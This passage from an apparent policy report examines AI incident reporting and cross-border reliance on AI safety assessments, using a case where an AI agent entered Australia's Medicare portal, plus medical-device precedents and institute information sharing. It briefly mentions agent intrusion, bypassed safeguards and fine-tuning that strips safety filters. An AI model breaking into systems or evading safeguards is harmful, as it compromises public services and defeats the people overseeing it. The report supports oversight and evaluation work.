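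When somebody else downloads an open-weight model and runs it as an agent, the developer has no record of what it does, however much money the developer has. If a copy of GLM-5.3 on a rented server had entered the Medicare portal, Z.ai could not have found the breach in its logs. The renter or the cloud company might have been able to find it, but none of the three sets of rules is aimed at them. For agents built on open models, Australia would have had to notice the intruder itself, which it failed to do in June.

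### Exposed weaknesses, lawsuits and overload

A report about a break-in describes a weak point, so it could help another attacker who obtains it. The Australian government at first withheld the full text of PM&C's review, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons. The risk grows with the number of governments that receive a report, because some have poor security and others run their own hacking operations.

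Such secrecy still allows the victim to be told. The owner of the affected system needs the technical details at once to repair it. Other governments mostly need to know what kind of model was involved, what it was trying to do and whether their own systems might be affected. They can learn this without receiving instructions for repeating the attack, and can get the technical details after the repair. OpenAI emailed only Services Australia, two weeks before the public heard anything, so the early notice did not expose the portal to anyone new. The four weeks of silence before that email had left the weakness open to anyone else who found it.

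Companies have their own reason to be cautious about reporting. Several Australian AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution over an incident that the government might never have found without the company's report. A less scrupulous company might decide to stop searching its old records. The proposed "failure to prevent" offence could make that more tempting, since a company's honest report might become the first evidence against it.

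Australia's 2024 cyber legislation offers a partial answer. To make businesses more willing to come forward, it limits how the government can use and share information that a company gives to the National Cyber Security Coordinator after an incident. Legislators could extend the same protection to AI incident reports while leaving the underlying conduct open to prosecution on other evidence. A mandatory reporting duty would also weaken the incentive to stay silent, because hiding an incident would itself be an offence. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome such a duty. Their support has some value, but they would give up little, because they already have teams for the work and the rule would also bind competitors that do not.

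Neither remedy does much to make a company look for incidents, and a deadline that starts at discovery slightly rewards a company for not looking. Only a duty to keep and search records would address the 54 days in the Medicare case, and that duty would be expensive for smaller developers.

The last worry is that small agencies would receive more reports than they could handle. Services Australia checked its inbox once a day, and WHO has seven permanent staff for bad medicines worldwide. One developer's review has already produced notices to more than 100 organisations. A geomastery blog post in *a harder target* says that Australia's official review of its national cyber strategy conceded that compliance reporting takes scarce specialists away from responding to incidents.

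That concession is about the work of writing reports, and developers would do most of that work under an AI rule. Receiving reports is still a burden, but a rule can keep it small. It can have developers send full reports only to the owner of the affected system and one named government contact, and put everything else in a periodic summary. A standard form like the OECD's would let an official see in a minute or two whether a report concerns a ministry's payroll or a page of public statistics. Choosing the reporting threshold is harder. A threshold as high as California's would exclude the Medicare breach. But if the rule covers every agent that downloads a file it should not have, an office of twelve people will miss the serious case among the trivial ones, much as Services Australia missed OpenAI's email on the day it came.

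## Proposals for accepting another country's AI assessment

Australia plans to have its own AI Safety Institute assess advanced models. A country without such an institute could use an assessment done elsewhere, as Zimbabwe did when it approved the dapivirine ring after a European review. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to organise this for AI, but most have not been put into practice. Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they studied had relatively stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

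### Recognising certificates

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (Kulothungan and Gupta, 2025) proposes mutual recognition agreements. An AI system certified in one region could operate in another if it met a shared baseline of safety and ethics. The two sides would agree on criteria for assessing risk, so that American or Asian regulators could accept an approval under the EU's AI Act. They would also accept each other's data protection rules, so that data could cross the border. Self-driving cars are an example of the problem these agreements are meant to solve. A car that meets European rules may not comply with Arizona's, and Chinese rules on keeping data inside the country obstruct foreign operators.

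This plan needs certificates on both sides, but hardly any exist for advanced general-purpose models. Kulothungan and Gupta themselves describe American oversight as mostly voluntary. The EU requires developers to evaluate these models but doesn't certify them before release. Even if certificates existed, the number of pairwise assessments would grow quickly with each new member, as it does for factory inspections.

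### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries' oversight of AI rather than individual firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a similar plan, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. National regulators would supervise any training run above a set amount of computing, currently 10²⁶ operations. An international agency would write common safeguards and check that each national system met them. Countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips.

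Belfield would build the agency up from the International Network, starting with joint evaluations and ending with trial inspections of data centres. He thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

The agency would assess each country once, so countries would not have to assess each other in pairs, and access to chips would give governments a strong reason to take part. But requiring certification for chip imports could hurt countries with weak regulators. Bangladesh, for example, would need a certified system for supervising frontier training before it could import the chips, even if nobody there was training a frontier model. A similar WHO rule on vaccines has already shut out one Bangladeshi company.

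The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing much more computing power than their predecessors. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for the plan. Certifying a country would usefully show that somebody competent supervises its developers, but a foreign health ministry would still need to find out whether a particular model suits its clinics.

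### A network of institutes

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, favors connecting many institutes over creating one authority. His model is internet security. After a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, separate response teams formed for different networks, sectors and countries. In 1990 they gained a forum for exchanging information, which still exists, but no central body took charge of every incident.

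For AI, Komaitis wants common standards, trusted channels for sensitive information, controlled access to models, and accreditation for institutes that can handle frontier systems safely. Evaluations done in London and Nairobi should be comparable. Evaluators in Nairobi might also notice problems with a local language or public service that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss.

This design gives late entrants more to do than the other designs do. Kenya's fraud tasks for the third joint test are a small example. The comparison with the internet is weakest on access, because a response team could examine its own network, while an institute in Nairobi can examine a closed model only if the company agrees. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Accreditation also requires an accreditor that all the members trust, so the network would need at least a small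 central body, much as PIC/S assesses each applicant on behalf of its members.

### A United Nations platform and the September call

The World Internet Conference has published two sets of proposals. In the first, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, recommend a platform under the United Nations, with a mandate from the General Assembly and some power to oversee compliance. They borrow from several older systems:

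- from WHO, the rules under which countries report disease outbreaks to one another;
- from civil aviation, common technical standards and accident investigation;
- from the standards bodies ISO and IEC, a shared way to authenticate AI-generated content;
- from the nuclear safety convention, reviews of each country by its peers.

The ideas borrowed from the WHO mainly concern outbreaks, so they would help more with incident alerts than with using another country's assessment. However, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also ask the major economies to recognise one another's test results, starting with high-risk uses. They observe that international rule-making usually takes years while AI changes in months or weeks, which is an argument against waiting for their own platform.

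The second set of proposals, which Qiao and colleagues published in November 2026, is more cautious. It starts with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and governments would "gradually explore mutual recognition of results" only after that. WHO similarly advises medicines regulators to build trust in phases.

A group of mostly European leaders has made a broader request. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. According to a Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined by then. Komaitis counted more than 30 countries in October. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

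*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release, involving qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can obtain trusted evaluation. UN members should consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI abilities cross agreed thresholds.

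The request for trusted evaluation in every region matters most for weak regulators. The leaders did not settle who would provide the evaluations, so the request would fit any of the designs above. Komaitis supports the testing and sharing but thinks the new body "deserves more thought". The United States, China and the United Kingdom had not signed when the Dutch government published the text on 22 September.

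### Following one model

Suppose a health ministry wants an AI assistant for nurses in rural clinics. A local company takes an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on the national treatment guidelines, writes its system prompt and connects it to patient records. The country's AI regulator has a dozen staff and cannot test the assistant properly. A foreign institute tested the original model six months ago, and the regulator would like to rely on its results.

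The AI regulator first has to establish that the two products are the same. A medicines regulator confirms that the tablets match the ones WHO assessed and come from the same factory. The AI regulator can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anything in the file changes. Here the hashes do not match, because fine-tuning altered the weights.

Next, the regulator checks what the institute tested. The tests, mostly in English, covered whether the model would help with hacking and biological weapons. The ministry is more worried about wrong doses, leaked records and mistakes in the local language. The regulator can still use the foreign report for part of its decision, but it needs local tests for the rest.

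A foreign assessment of a medicine usually covers most of what the importing country needs to know. For the nurses' assistant it covers much less, and each change to the system affects it differently:

| What changed | How the regulator could find out | What the foreign result is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compare hashes if it has the files; otherwise trust the developer's version label | Dangerous abilities probably remain; refusals may not |
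| Instructions | Ask the company that deployed the model | Much the same |
| Safeguards, such as filters on answers | Ask the company, or try a few forbidden requests | Findings about ability hold; findings about misuse may not |
| Tools, such as access to records or the web | Ask the company | A warning still counts; a reassuring result may not |

A regulator can rely more on another country's finding that a model has a dangerous ability than on a finding that it lacks one. If an institute shows that a model can break into a company network, that finding still holds when somebody gives the model new tools. But a model that failed the test might succeed with better tools. Qiao and colleagues want evaluators to report a model's harmful abilities separately from the risk that remains after safeguards, which would help regulators who rely on the assessment see which findings still apply.

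If the sameness rule cancels the foreign result after any change, hardly any system in use will qualify. A looser rule could measure the size of the change, as the EU's compute threshold for modified models does, but a model with its safeguards removed would then count as the same model. A rule for relying on foreign assessments would have to depend on which behaviour the change affects, which is harder to check than compute.

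### How regulators of medical devices handle change

Medical devices are a closer precedent for AI than medicines, because they include software and manufacturers often modify them. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) explains how an authority can rely on a foreign decision about devices.

Brazil's regulator shortens its review if a device is "essentially identical" to the one a trusted foreign authority approved. The technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and results of safety studies must all match. The nurses' assistant would fail at least the intended-use requirement, because the original developer released a general-purpose model. Singapore also offers a shorter review, and one of its conditions is that the intended use is not essentially different.

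IMDRF advises an authority to settle several questions before it relies on anyone:

- How will it learn about later changes, recalls and withdrawals?
- If the foreign authority takes the device off the market, does the device stay eligible at home, and does the reason matter?
- Did the foreign authority carry out a full review, or did it rely on somebody else's?

The last question would matter a good deal for AI. If Kenya relied on Singapore's assessment, and Singapore had relied on Britain's, three countries would have approved a model based on one test. Officials might well mistake the three approvals for independent confirmation.

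Medical device regulators also share audits of manufacturers through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, in which one audit can satisfy several authorities. Outside organisations carry out the audits, and the authorities jointly approve these organisations and reassess them every year. Other regulators can use the audit reports without taking part in the approvals or reassessments.

This approach suits a changing product because it examines how the company works, not just one version of the product. An AI auditor could check whether a developer repeats its dangerous-capability tests before each update and acts on the results. A late-entrant developer could then show one audit to many governments. The auditor would need to see real release decisions, because xAI's published framework had little to do with its releases. Such an audit covers only what the developer controls, so it would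 not cover the company that fine-tuned the nurses' assistant.

IMDRF leaves the details to each authority, which should remain free to change or end its reliance programme. It also suggests starting with what existing law allows. An authority that can accept foreign audits but not foreign product reviews could begin with the audits while it seeks new powers.

### How soon a result expires

A factory certificate from the East African authorities lasts three years, and a WHO listing of a regulator lasts five. Assessments of AI models go out of date much sooner. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If a regulator had started reviewing it that day and taken the 90 days that WHO's collaborative procedure allows for medicines, it would have finished on 14 September. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had much stronger hacking abilities, in August, before that review would have ended.

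The decision would still have had some use, because people keep using older models. An open-weight file also stays as it was when tested. But testers may later find prompts or tools that draw more ability out of it, so a reassuring result can become wrong. With a closed model, the company can also change the weights or filters without telling anyone abroad.

Tests can also become less reliable over time. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's institute, explains that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being more capable. Evaluators can keep some questions secret, but the post says this would reduce the problem substantially only if they withheld a large share.

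Qiao and colleagues recommend a review after every major new version, a retest after a developer corrects a fault, and a review date in each record. This combination is sensible because scheduled reviews catch changes that nobody reports. They do not specify how many months should pass before a scheduled review. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so any conclusion about how a model compares with others should probably be reviewed within a year.

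### When nobody can recall the weights

After the cough-syrup poisonings, health workers in The Gambia went from house to house collecting the bottles. Nobody can recall published weights this way, because users may have copied them to any number of machines. If the foreign institute found a serious danger after the nurses' assistant went into use, the regulator could tell the ministry to switch it off and order local hosting companies to remove the model, but criminals would still have their copies.

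An assessment can prevent an open model from spreading only if it comes before the weights are released and somebody acts on it. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. A small regulator could have done little in four days, and could not have stopped a Chinese company anyway. A country with a small regulator relies on foreign testers to find the danger and on the developer or its government to hold the model back.

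Qiao and colleagues suggest releasing open models in phases according to their abilities and the risk of misuse, and keeping records of who uses and redistributes them. These records would help regulators warn hospitals and businesses, though not people who avoid registering. Permanent copies do let another laboratory repeat the test years later, which may be impossible with a closed model that its developer has retired.

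### What a relying regulator has to see

A score is not enough, as Singapore's error in the first joint test showed. The Canadian post sets out the minimum that an evaluator should report:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it applies to;
- what the evaluator measured and how;
- the exact model version and settings, including any instructions the model received;
- the limits and statistical uncertainty of the result;
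- any conflict of interest.

Uncertainty in test scores can change which model a ministry chooses. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 74% to 89%. A ministry that pays more for a model that scored 87 might be paying for a difference due to chance.

To apply the result to a modified system, the regulator would also want the prompts, the scoring code and a sample of the transcripts. It could then rerun part of the test on the nurses' assistant and see whether the answers had changed. This is far less work than designing a test, but the regulator would still need somebody who can run it.

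### What the institutes hold back

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold some of this. Questions about weapons may contain dangerous answers, and a full account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. The Canadian post recommends giving the public a general account, trusted bodies such as governments more detail under controls, and the developer the details it needs to fix the fault. When the questions must stay secret, evaluators can still explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps publish some similar but harmless questions.

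Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by whether the British and American institutes should share it with the rest of the International Network:

| Tier | Examples | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons on running an institute | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Detailed test methods, results shared after a model's release, forecasts of risk | Decide case by case |
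| "High trust" | Results before release, access to unreleased models, weights, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | Do not share with the Network by default; perhaps share with single allies |

Much of the reasoning concerns commercial secrecy. The institutes depend on companies' goodwill for access, and a company whose secrets leaked might stop cooperating. Leaks could also help rival states or criminals. Thurnherr expects goodwill to matter less if the institutes gain legal power to demand information.

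The tiers are reasonable from the institutes' point of view, but they do not favour relying on another country's assessment. The first tier would help a country run its own tests. A country that wants to rely on another country's tests needs the results and methods in the middle tier, and the last tier would provide an early warning. Thurnherr is writing about members of the Network, and most weak regulators are not members.

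These regulators could start with public reports, as IMDRF advises for medical devices, and ask only for what they need to make a decision. For models already on the market, an AI institute could also let named officials read its full reports on a secure website, as WHO does for medicines. A small agency would then not need its own secure system, though sharing the reports would still require the developers' consent.

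Sharing also carries a scientific risk. Thurnherr warns that institutes which avoid all duplicated work could end up with a research "monoculture" in which nobody checks the common method. Some duplication is worthwhile because it can expose errors, as it did with Singapore's.

### Washington's request about British testing

An assessor can also lose access to the models. According to the Telegraph, a British newspaper, the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute before release. The newspaper reported on 11 October 2026 that the administration had reversed this request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relays the report and adds that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had immediately commented. The account therefore rests on one newspaper,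 and it is unclear how long the request stood or how many tests it stopped.

If the report is right, one of the world's most experienced institutes could do part of its work only while another government allowed it. A country that relied on British assessments would have lost the early ones because of a decision in Washington it had no part in. It might not have noticed, because an institute publishes nothing about a model it has not seen.

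Medicines regulators have more leverage than AI institutes. A company that withholds its data from the European Medicines Agency cannot get a European licence, so it has a commercial reason to share the data. AI institutes would have similar leverage if governments legally required the pre-release testing proposed in the September call, although American companies might then face conflicting demands from two governments.

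A country that relies on another country's AI assessments can protect itself by using more than one assessor. Its reliance is also safer when the model is open-weight, because published weights can't be recalled and no government can withdraw a tester's access to them.

### American and Chinese assessors

WHO can keep one list of trusted medicines regulators for the whole world. A similar list for AI would need both the United States and China to accept it, and they are moving apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The International Network includes the United States but not China. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh object to standards and rules that "small cliques" of countries write for themselves, and want the United Nations to lead instead. Belfield's chip agreement would build on American export controls, which China is unlikely to see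 as neutral.

If a list of accepted assessors left out Chinese bodies, Chinese developers would have to depend on assessments by rival governments. If it included Chinese bodies, American companies would probably refuse to show them unreleased models. Either way, a country that buys from both sides could annoy one of its suppliers.

An AI regulator could instead draw up its own list of foreign sources to trust, just as IMDRF allows a device regulator to trust one foreign authority for product reviews and another for inspections. Rivalry can make some findings more credible. The American institute had no obvious reason to flatter Z.ai, so its favourable finding on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking deserves some weight. The poor safety ratings that a Chinese state think tank gave to Chinese models also deserve some weight.

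However, most of those ratings are anonymous, and Chinese testers can try closed American models only as ordinary customers, if at all. For now, a small country can get a fairly good cross-check on Chinese open-weight models, but for the most capable American models it relies largely on the developers and the institutes they give access to.
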